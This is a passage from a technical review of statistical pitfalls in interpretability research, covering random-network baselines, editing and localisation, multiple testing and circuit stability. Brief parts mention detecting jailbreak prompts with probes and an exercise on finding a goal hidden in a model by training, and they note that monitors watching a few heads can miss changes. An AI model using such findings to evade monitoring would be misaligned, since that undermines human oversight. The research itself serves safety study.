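A model that has learned nothing can also score well on a test. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) trained small masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words, on about 10 million words of text. Some started with word vectors derived from images. Early in training, these models briefly led the ordinary ones by 17 points on an entity-tracking test from the BabyLM competition.

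Bylinina then tested the models before training and found that they scored about 42 per cent, far above the nominal chance level. She attributes this to the lengths of the answer options and the frequencies of their words. For example, an untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1/50,000, or a log-probability of −10.8. A two-token answer then scores −21.6 and a four-token answer −43.3, whatever they contain. Because shorter answers score higher, the model beats guessing whenever the right option tends to be the shortest.

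Training removed this accidental advantage, and the image-based vectors only delayed the loss by about 1,000 steps. The 17-point lead appeared with all three ways of computing the vectors, so repeating the experiment had not exposed the problem. But the lead almost vanished with larger vocabularies, and the models consistently did best on items with five operations and worst on items with none, the reverse of their real difficulty. Bylinina recommends testing the model at step 0, which takes very little work. On her own test of visual knowledge, untrained models scored 49 to 51 per cent, as they should with two options.

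### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and froze random parts of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary SAEs on randomised versions of the Pythia models. For two versions, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and in one of these they also replaced the token embeddings. A third version used the model's weights from before training. As a negative control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

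They then scored written descriptions of the features, much as Korznikov and colleagues did.

| Network | Description score | Variety of tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises with depth |
| Random weights | Similar in many settings | Low at all depths |
| Trained, with random input vectors | Near chance | High at all depths |

The scores for trained and random networks largely overlapped in the biggest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but differed more in the smallest. Several measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations were also similar between the two kinds of network.

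The variety of tokens did separate the networks. Heap and colleagues measured it by entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In trained networks, deeper features covered more varied tokens, such as words about economic development.

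Entropy was high even in the negative control, where the features had no clear meaning, so high entropy alone is not a sign of an abstract concept. Only the trained network had features that combined high entropy with accurate descriptions. A researcher who claims to have found an abstract feature should therefore report both its entropy and the accuracy of its description.

### Random networks have real structure

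It would be wrong to treat every positive result on a random network as an error. Suppose a word vector x combines a few active features z along directions D, so that x = Dz. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The same features are active as before, but along new directions. If an SAE finds a "papers" feature in this output, the feature is real, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned it.

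Heap and colleagues also found that random layers with a non-linear step can make their input look sparser, so a random network may add structure as well as preserve it. They leave open which effect explains their results. They note that others found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and in models of chess. Language may be a special case, because a rare word often corresponds to a concept. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once need not be rare or tied to one input symbol.

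A claim about training therefore depends on how much better the trained network scores than the random one. If the random network also scores well, the finding is weaker evidence about learning, but that does not make it false.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

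The paper argues that an explanation of a network is also an estimate from limited data, and needs the same precautions as an estimate of a drug's effect. A researcher has to choose which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation to allow, and how to measure error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

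where D measures how far apart two answers are. For a probe, the questions ask which label goes with an activation, and the allowed explanations are linear classifiers. For a circuit, they ask what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is replaced, and the allowed explanations are parts of the network.

This framing separates four problems that need different remedies. The estimate may be noisy, every allowed explanation may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the measured quantity may not match the claim. Citing a probe's accuracy as proof that the network computes something is an example of the last.

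More data would not help when several explanations fit equally well, as happens when a model has two identical pathways. Suppose A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. Either one alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, and both are the same size, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't help us choose between them. But if we set A to 1, the network always outputs 1, while a circuit containing only B still outputs X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. This intervention rules out the circuit with only B, and setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit containing both.

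An untrained network deals with a different problem, which is whether the method would have found something anyway. The paper uses the p-value formula from the random-circuit test, with random networks in place of random circuits, and applies it to three probing results with 100 random networks each:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of BERT, an early language model, did much better than guessing. No layer was distinguishable from the random networks.
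- For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.
- For the coordinates of places, the word vectors of Pythia-160M already explained about 45 per cent of the variance (an R² of 0.45). After passing through random layers, they still explained about 38 per cent. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, though the gain over the word vectors was small.

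Despite the sentiment result, BERT's layers may contain information about sentiment. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words, so if we compare against guessing, we credit the network with information that was already in its input.

What to randomise depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered at all. Randomising everything except the trained word vectors, as in the test on places, shows what the later layers add to them. Randomising a single block tests that block's contribution. A random rotation of the activations is a useful control for claims about individual neurons but a poor one for linear probes, which usually perform just as well on rotated activations.

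The paper argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its response to the possible objection that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, and describes passing the random-network test as a low bar.

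### Maps flexible enough to explain anything

Methods that intervene on a network to search for a hypothesised variable, such as DAS and its non-linear extensions, need the same check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks.

Suppose a random layer gives every input a different activation. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activation, compute whatever variable the hypothesis requires, and turn the altered result back into an activation that produces the predicted output. The intervention succeeds even though the map, rather than the network, computes the variable. If the variable is the carry in an addition, for example, the map could recover both numbers and add them.

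Arad and colleagues raised this concern about the non-linear entries in their competition. A researcher who uses a non-linear map should also fit one of the same size, with the same amount of data, to a randomised copy of the network. If the second map predicts the effects of interventions on the copy as well as the first does on the trained network, the first map's success is not evidence that the trained network learned the algorithm.

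## Does knowing the place help to edit, steer or train the model?

Researchers often defend a localisation by using it to change the model's behaviour, for example by arguing that a few heads carry truthfulness because changing their output makes the model more truthful. But an edit at one place can't show whether edits elsewhere would have worked as well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, list three questions that a successful edit leaves open: whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether an edit elsewhere could achieve the same change, and whether the suggested place is the best one.

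The comparison also has to use the best edit available at each place. Suppose a standard recipe raises a score by 0.30 at the chosen heads and by 0.05 at random heads. If a better recipe would raise it by 0.40 at both, the original gap reflects the choice of recipe rather than an advantage of the chosen heads.

### Truthfulness in sixteen heads

Wang and Veitch (2025) found a case of this kind in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They repeated an earlier study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads. The test questions come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads to distinguish truthful answers from false ones, and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

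The earlier study edits a head by subtracting its average activation on false answers from its average on truthful ones, then adding a multiple of the difference to the head's output at every token. Fine-tuned GPT models then score the new answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main measure is the average truthfulness score multiplied by the average informativeness score.

With this edit, the 16 chosen heads did much better than 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. Sixteen random sets are too few to give such a small p-value without further assumptions about the scores. By the standards of most papers, the result is strong and the random baseline is sensible.

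Wang and Veitch questioned the method because it uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edit. If a head's activations barely differ between truthful and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and the average difference will be mostly noise. The edit will then fail at that head even if a better edit would succeed there.

They therefore trained the edit. In each layer, it adds this vector to the residual stream:

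edit = (a · o) × Wb

Here o holds the outputs of the layer's heads, and W is the model's matrix for writing those outputs to the residual stream. The learned parameters are a, which sets the strength of the edit on each token, and b, which sets its direction. To confine the edit to certain heads, they fixed b at zero for all the others.

The training data are pairs of a truthful and a false answer to the same question. Let s be the amount by which the edit raises the log-odds of the truthful answer over the false one. Training minimises

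(s − 1/(2τ))²

averaged over the pairs. Wang and Veitch tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which set targets for s between 5 and 1. In other words, the edit should multiply the odds by a factor between about 148 and 2.7, but no more, so that the rest of the model's behaviour changes as little as possible.

| Place | Average-difference edit | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads chosen by probing | Much better than random heads | About as good as editing all heads |
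| 16 random heads | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the chosen heads |
| One random head | | As good for 5 of the 24 heads tried |

The second row uses the same random sets in both columns, so the large difference between chosen and random heads came from the recipe.

Wang and Veitch also tried single heads, because sixteen might be too many. Five of 24 random heads were enough on their own, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If that rate is typical, about 210 of the model's heads would be enough, although a sample of 24 is compatible with anything from about 70 to 430. The rate also explains why the larger random sets succeeded, since the probability that 16 random heads include at least one such head is 1 − (19/24)¹⁶, or about 98 per cent.

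Edits to the other 19 heads worked less well, so the choice of head matters when the edit is confined to one head. But high probe accuracy did not distinguish the heads where editing worked.

### Why a trained edit can work almost anywhere

The trained edit has learned from 6,560 pairs of answers what makes the model's output more truthful, so it only needs a way to add this information to the residual stream, where later layers will read it. Its success shows that later layers respond to what it adds, but not that the head supplied anything similar before the edit.

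A rough calculation shows how far an edit to a few heads can move the residual stream in a chosen direction. In Alpaca-7B, one head can write to 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. Suppose the model becomes more truthful when the stream moves along some direction t. If the head's 128 dimensions are unrelated to t, they will on average contain 1/32 of its squared length. The best vector the head can write then has a cosine similarity of √(1/32), or 0.18, with t, so an edit 5.7 times as long as a direct push along t would move the stream equally far in that direction. The edit would also move the stream in other directions, but training can look for a version in which this does little harm. Sixteen heads together can write to as many as 2,048 dimensions, which raises the cosine to 0.71.

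The edits are only partly local, because Wang and Veitch restrict *b* to the chosen heads but put no such restriction on *a* in their formulas. The strength of an edit that writes through one head can therefore depend on all 32 heads in the layer, possibly including some that probing had picked. The comparison between chosen and random heads is still even, since both have this advantage. Restricting *a* as well would be a stricter test of whether one head is enough.

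Anyone who repeats the experiment should also tune the training settings separately for each number of heads. Edits to single heads worked best with a learning rate 20 times as high as edits to all heads, so using the same settings throughout could make small sets of heads look worse than they are.

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit by itself is little or no evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. Their experiment tested only truthfulness in one model, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that the inference from "an edit works here" to "the behaviour is here" is unsafe, and in this case the evidence looked as good as such evidence can. The problem is worst for optimised edits. Ordinary activation patching leaves much less freedom, because the inserted activation comes from another prompt and is not adjusted to produce the desired answer. Matched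 controls for steering, such as Raj's, do not address this problem, because they vary the direction while keeping the place fixed.

On one measure, trained edits still worked slightly better at the probed heads than at random ones. This was a multiple-choice version of the test, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, but they don't regard this as rigorous evidence. Even if they are right, someone who monitored truthfulness by watching only those 16 heads could miss a change at almost any other set of heads that made the model more or less truthful.

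### Facts: where they are and where to edit them

The same question arose earlier for factual recall. ROME, an editing method from 2022, replaces a fact by slightly changing the weights of one MLP block. It edits early-middle blocks because causal tracing, the form of activation patching that uses noise, showed the largest average effect there.

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact and tried to replace it by editing each of nine layers in turn. If tracing shows where to edit, replacement should work best for the facts with the largest tracing effects at the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding tracing effects raised this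 only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing effects alone explained 1.6 per cent.

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7 per cent probably shows mainly that the last layer is a poor place to edit.

Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. These results are harder to dismiss because the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5 per cent on average, and so left more to predict. Tracing effects still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name, a situation almost the same as in tracing, but even then tracing effects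 added only about 3 points.

Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information about a fact over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. But they also point out that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that where information enters the residual stream should matter.

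Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong. It answers the question of where the model carries a fact as it processes a prompt, and that turned out to be a different question from where to intervene. Tracing also helped with a broader choice, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject's name, the position that tracing had singled out, than at other tokens. It did not help to choose a layer for a particular fact. (The tests cover short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.)

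A recent experiment suggests that whether knowing the place helps also depends on the editing method. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a small Pythia model with six blocks on 720,000 invented facts, each linking a subject and a relationship to one of 400 objects. Because they had written all the facts, they could measure exactly how much an edit damaged the others. The model was also small enough that they could fine-tune every subset of its blocks, changing the MLP layers, the attention layers or both, for a total of 189 options. Testing every option is better than using a random baseline, because it can show how the suggested place ranks among all the alternatives.

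Patching pointed to the first block at the subject's position, and ROME worked best there. Fine-tuning was less sensitive to location. Training the MLP or attention layer of a single block was enough to change one fact or ten, and the choice of layer mainly affected how many other facts the model retained. For edits to ten facts, the best choices were the first MLP layer, the last MLP layer and the last attention layer. The patching results gave a reason to choose the first MLP layer, but no reason to prefer the last block.

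The best place to edit also depends on how far the edit should reach. In a second dataset, Iofinova and Alistarh made one relationship fully determine another, so editing the first should also change the second. Fine-tuning the last MLP layer, which had protected unrelated facts well in the first dataset, tended to leave the linked fact unchanged. The model and its sentences are too artificial to show which layers to edit in a large language model, but the results show that, for the same facts, the layers patching identifies can match the best layers for one editing method and not for another. In Asiaee's experiments on training, layers chosen by patching also had no clear advantage over random ones.

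### Amplifying heads that affect the answer directly

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) used localisation to correct errors in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to close the brackets in short pieces of code. For example, "print(str(str(str(501" should be followed by four closing brackets, which the models treat as a single token. None of the four GPT-2 models ever got this right.

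Rai and colleagues ranked heads in two ways. The first method uses only a head's direct contribution to the output. It converts the head's output into token scores, skipping all later layers, and checks whether the right number of brackets scores higher than the wrong ones. Heads that pass this test reliably for more of the four possible numbers rank higher. The second method ranks heads by activation patching, as in a search for a circuit. In both cases, they then multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.

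Amplifying the top ten heads under the direct ranking raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 per cent on prompts that need three or four brackets. The patching ranking worked about as well in models with more than a billion parameters. In the three smaller GPT-2 models, amplifying as many as 60 heads from the patching ranking did not help on prompts that need four brackets.

A further test suggests why amplifying the circuit's heads worked less well. A circuit includes heads that do intermediate work, such as moving information from one token to another. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten heads from the direct ranking gave about 100 per cent accuracy. When Rai and colleagues also amplified five circuit heads that act at earlier tokens, accuracy fell to 4 per cent. A model may need a head's output at its normal strength and fail when that output is larger. The circuit's worse result is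 therefore evidence against using it to choose which heads to amplify, but hardly any evidence against it as an account of how the model closes brackets.

The direct ranking also had the advantage of being learned from labelled four-bracket examples. Patching could not use any four-bracket prompts in the GPT-2 models, because it requires prompts that the model gets right. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since the patching ranking still worked in GPT-2 XL, which had failed on both three and four brackets.

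As with truthfulness, more than one set of heads worked. In Pythia-6.9B, the top five heads under the two rankings had one head in common. Amplifying the other four heads from either ranking gave about 100 per cent accuracy.

Rai and colleagues also tried the direct ranking on arithmetic, amplifying 30 heads. The table gives accuracy before and after, in per cent.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
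|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 17.50 → 17.50 | 19.66 → 23.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25.41 → 31.66 | 0.00 → 2.50 | 14.41 → 34.66 | 19.91 → 34.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.33 → 84.33 | 87.91 → 88.00 | 74.08 → 80.08 | 78.16 → 79.91 |

The paper's headline gain of about 20 points is for multiplication in Pythia. The average gain over all twelve cases is 4.8 points, and Pythia's multiplication and division account for three fifths of the total gain. The only baseline is the unsteered model. Without also steering heads chosen by the patching ranking or at random, these results can't show that the direct ranking found better heads for arithmetic, or even that the choice of heads mattered.

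The size of the test set is also unclear. The paper reports 350 questions, but 17.50 per cent of 350 is 61.25, which is not a whole number. All the percentages fit a total of 1,200, in which case Llama's gain on subtraction would be one question.

The multiplication questions may be easier than their number range suggests. Rai and colleagues drew both numbers from 0 to 500 and required the answer to lie in the same range. If they drew the numbers uniformly and discarded larger products, about 24 per cent of the questions would involve multiplying by 0, and another 24 per cent would involve multiplying by 1. Answering 0 whenever either number is 0, and otherwise repeating the larger number, would then score about 48 per cent, well above the steered model's 34.66 per cent. Such shortcuts would also explain how GPT-2 XL can score 17.5 per cent on multiplication while getting every addition wrong.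 Reporting accuracy separately for questions without a 0 or 1 would show whether steering improved multiplication beyond these easy cases.

### How much should a lost comparison count?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when an interpretability method performs worse than a simpler one. The dispute became prominent in 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly on a practical task and that it would deprioritise research on them.

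Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had a good reason for setting a practical test. We have no list of the true concepts inside a language model to check an SAE's features against. SAEs can reconstruct activations more accurately every year without our knowing whether they are getting closer to anything useful. A practical task gives the method a clear way to fail. If SAEs are a large step forward, they should make something new possible, or at least come close to the best alternative.

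The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Smith and colleagues chose this task because they expected SAEs to have an advantage. A detector based on a few meaningful features should be less able to rely on incidental patterns in the training data, and so cope better with new kinds of prompts. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

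A linear probe on the full activation was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector based on one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. A detector based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of that gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation also did worse than one on the original, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

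The SAEs did help the team find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly favours the probe, which might otherwise have relied on them. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could detect such accidental patterns about as well.

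Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment tested the wrong claim. He argued that it tested whether detectors generalise better when they use few concepts, which could be false even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the team, answered that the decision rested on several failures, not just this one. He would have accepted a narrow loss, but in his view a large gap means that the SAE failed to find the right concept.

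Marks also distinguishes between two ways SAEs can lose. If they lose to another interpretability technique, the credit goes to a different way of studying a model's internals. If they lose to a method that involves no interpretability, the task needed less interpretability than researchers had thought, which should concern the whole field. His example of the second case is an exercise in which teams tried to discover a goal that others had trained into a model. Searching the training data by meaning was a good way to find the goal, and it requires no access to the model's activations.

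The linear probe is hard to place in this scheme. It uses the model's internal activations, but Marks counts it as a method without interpretability when researchers use only its outputs and never examine the direction it has learned. That makes sense if the question is whether understanding the model helped. The relevant question for a localisation claim is whether the method had access to the activations.

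| A method loses to | What this counts against | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of edit at random places | The claim that this place is special for control | The claim that the model carries the information here, if patching supports it |
| A simpler method that reads activations | The claim that the method finds something better | The claim that the information is in these activations |
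| A method that sees only the text | The claim that this task requires looking inside | The claim that the model computes the answer in a particular way, if other evidence supports it |

The probe's success at detecting harmful requests belongs in the second row. It counts against SAEs, but it supports the claim that the activations at that layer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. To find out whether this task requires activations, we would have to compare the probe with a good classifier that reads only the prompt, much as Subhnil and colleagues tested their probes against features of the text.

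Another participant in the discussion objected to starting from a human definition of harm. A probe trained on labelled examples is nearly the ideal tool for finding whatever the labels describe. If the model uses a slightly different concept, an SAE that found it would score worse than the probe because it described the model correctly. The participant proposed predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of a claim about mechanism, because methods would be scored against what the model does.

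Marks would look for tasks that lack the data to train a good probe. Suppose we want to predict people's occupations from their biographies, but in all our examples the nurses are women and the professors are men. No probe trained on these examples can tell occupation from gender. A researcher who recognises the features for gender can switch them off and keep the rest. Deleting gendered words also worked well on such a task, and Marks accepts this as evidence that the task was easier than it had seemed. He still expects harder cases where no simple substitute exists, though another researcher doubted that these would be common if people put enough effort into collecting data.

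*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) argues that what a method teaches us about a model should be judged separately from how much it improves some practical measure, since a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Looking inside a model takes extra work. If researchers who do this work must also beat methods that skip it, the projects that survive will be those that improve the measure, whether or not they explain anything. The bracket experiment shows that this danger is real, because anyone who judged the circuit in GPT-2 Medium only by the effect of amplifying it would have discarded heads that may well be part of the mechanism.

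But this argument doesn't exempt a method from every comparison. Causal tracing's failure to guide edits would be no objection to a paper that claims only to show where a model carries a fact, but that paper would still have to show that other places carry it less. A claim to understand the model also needs to be compared with rival explanations, and the natural test is to predict something about the model that nobody has yet observed, as Tang and colleagues did with CodeLlama's errors in entity tracking. An explanation based only on the wording of the prompts could have been tested in the same way, and if it had predicted the same errors, they would have been no evidence for the mechanism.

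## Measuring uncertainty and reporting the result

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a comparison can be misleading if the researcher treats the method and the baseline differently or mistakes chance variation for a real effect. The usual errors are scoring a circuit on the prompts used to select it, tuning the method but not the baseline, trying many circuits and reporting only the best, and relying on a single random seed.

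### Choosing and scoring on the same prompts

Suppose a search produces 20 circuits, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent. On a sample of 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of 4 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87 per cent, 7 points more than it would on new prompts.

A researcher needs three separate sets of prompts: one for finding circuits, one for choosing their size and other settings, and one for scoring the finished circuit and its baselines.

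IOI prompts come from a few templates, so a random split may put prompts that differ only in their names into different sets. A good score then shows that the circuit works for new names, but testing whether it works for new phrasings requires splitting by template. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends checking whether test data could have influenced tuning or prompt design and, if so, confirming the result on stricter held-out data.

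### Tuning both sides equally

If a method's score varies between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 50 settings will beat the average one by about 4.5 points. A baseline run once on its default settings has a disadvantage of about that size. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove it, because some settings really are better. The baseline needs the same number of trials or the same amount of computation. When Zhang and Wang compared their corrected gradient estimates with integrated gradients, they also reported the difference with equal computation, which was 1.2 percentage points in the hardest case.

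With equal tuning, the method and the baseline often get similar results. A non-significant difference doesn't show that they are equally good, because a small test can miss a large difference. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which covers a neighbouring field, recommends deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, then testing whether the true difference is smaller than that.

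In the invented ten-head example, the patching search scored 0.01 higher than the activation ranking on 1,000 prompts. If we treat the scores as independent, the 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.017 to 0.037. We can call the two methods equivalent if differences below 0.05 don't matter, but not if a difference of 0.02 matters.

### Trying many circuits

At a threshold of 0.05, a circuit that is no better than a random set has a one in twenty chance of passing. With 20 such circuits and independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

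The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 circuits needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. That takes at least 399 random draws, since the smallest p-value 399 draws can give is 1/400 = 0.0025. With 399 draws, one random set that performs as well as the circuit raises p to 2/400 = 0.005, and the circuit misses the threshold. With 1,999 draws, up to four random sets can perform as well as the circuit before it misses the threshold. Circuits with the same number of heads in each layer can share one collection of random sets, which saves most of the computation.

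Testing the winner on new prompts does not solve this problem, because some random sets are better than others. In Rai and Ganguly's jet classifier, 4 per cent of the random sets did as well as the chosen six heads. Someone who tried 20 random sets would have a 56 per cent chance of finding at least one that good, and it would probably do about as well on new data. That set would truly rank near the top, but its rank would not be evidence that the researcher had a good way of finding circuits.

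The number of tests has to include every circuit that the researcher would have reported if it had scored best, even those from abandoned settings. For a scan of 144 places, such as Li and colleagues' search for the effect of a hint, correcting for the number of tests would require 2,879 draws per place.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the aim is a list of promising candidates. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) contrasts it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. For 20 tests, the procedure accepts the k smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/20. If ten of the 20 circuits each beat all 39 random sets, their p-values are 1/40 = 0.025, and all ten pass.

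### How much circuits change between runs

A circuit can vary by chance with the sample of prompts, the search and the model's training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes running a method with several seeds and averaging the similarity between every pair of results. Repeating the training is harder, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that most models come without alternative training runs. It suggests using the Pythia and OLMo 2 families to check how results vary across training runs.

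Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG depend on the prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. For the main test, they made 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset by drawing prompts from it at random, with repeats allowed, until each resample was as large as the original. They then ran the whole circuit search on each resample.

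| Change to the prompts | Average overlap between circuits | Answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Overlap again means shared connections as a fraction of those in either circuit, so two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72 per cent of their connections. (The last row omits subject–verb agreement, so it is not fully comparable with the others.)

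Méloux and colleagues infer that individual connections vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. However, new prompts should change a circuit about as much as a bootstrap resample of the same size does, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows. The figure of 0.561 may overstate how much a circuit found on fresh data would differ.

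Part of the variation comes from the model. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect, and with EAP's single-gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces this noise tenfold, so strong connections can still be stable, but those near the cut-off may enter or leave the circuit with each new sample of prompts.

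The choice of settings also affected which circuit was found. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues changed both the replacement value and the way of combining scores across prompts. One combination gave a circuit of 28 connections and the other a circuit of ten, with only three connections in common. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the model's answer at similar rates, on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts. The results for the other two tasks in this model are less informative. Every circuit for those tasks disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so low overlap between them may only mean that the search failed.

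They recommend reporting the average overlap from at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that this measure treats all connections as equally important and could hide a stable core of connections. Reporting how often each connection appears would reveal such a core.

### What certified circuits guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use this instability to decide which components to keep. They delete each example from the dataset with probability q, search for a circuit using the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component in the final circuit only if they are 99.9 per cent confident that more than a share τ of such searches would select it. In the main image experiments, q was 0.6 and τ was 0.95.

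Replacing an example makes no difference to searches that delete it. If someone replaces one example, 60 per cent of searches delete it anyway, so at most 40 per cent can change their result. A component that 95 per cent of searches selected therefore keeps at least 55 per cent. With r replacements, a share qʳ of searches delete all of them, so the component keeps its majority as long as

qʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

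Here the right-hand side is 0.55. One replacement is safe, since 0.6 is larger, but two are not, since 0.6² is 0.36.

Anani and colleagues say the circuit is guaranteed to stay unchanged, but this argument does not support a guarantee that strong. A component selected by 55 per cent of searches on the altered data would have a majority but fall short of the 95 per cent needed to enter the circuit again.

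Either way, the guarantee covers only the choice of examples. A search that always returned the last layer's heads would be perfectly stable on any task.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached full accuracy with 12.9 per cent of the connections, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30 per cent. But the researchers tuned q and τ for each language task and reported the best configuration. EAP-IG has neither setting, so some of the difference in circuit size may come from the extra tuning.

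Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. On photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, the circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the full network 7 per cent. But a circuit that always named its own class would score 100 per cent on this test, so each circuit also needs testing on images of other classes as a control.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) offer a different guarantee, which applies to a circuit after the search has found it. They use verification software to prove that the circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a small region around each test image. They can also prove this for every replacement value in a range.

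On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only 46.5 per cent of circuits from an ordinary search passed the input test. Circuits from the verified search always pass, because it accepts only changes it can prove safe. They were slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16, and each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second. Hadad and colleagues tested only small image networks, because verification software cannot yet handle large models.

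They also distinguish several kinds of minimality. Suppose one component of a circuit gives the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing the cancelling pair together does not. A test that removes components one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that all three are essential.

Neither kind of certificate rules out other circuits that do the task equally well, so a certified circuit still needs a comparison with random sets.

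### Reproducing published explanations

Another way to check a result is to have someone else repeat the analysis, and researchers have begun using AI agents for this. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examined whether agreement with published findings is a good test of such agents. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one did. The agent designed its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls per component.

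In the baseline, the same model received a fixed batch of experimental results and had one attempt at an answer. Its answers agreed with the published descriptions about as well as the agent's did. Without this comparison, readers might have attributed the agent's agreement with experts to its ability to design experiments.

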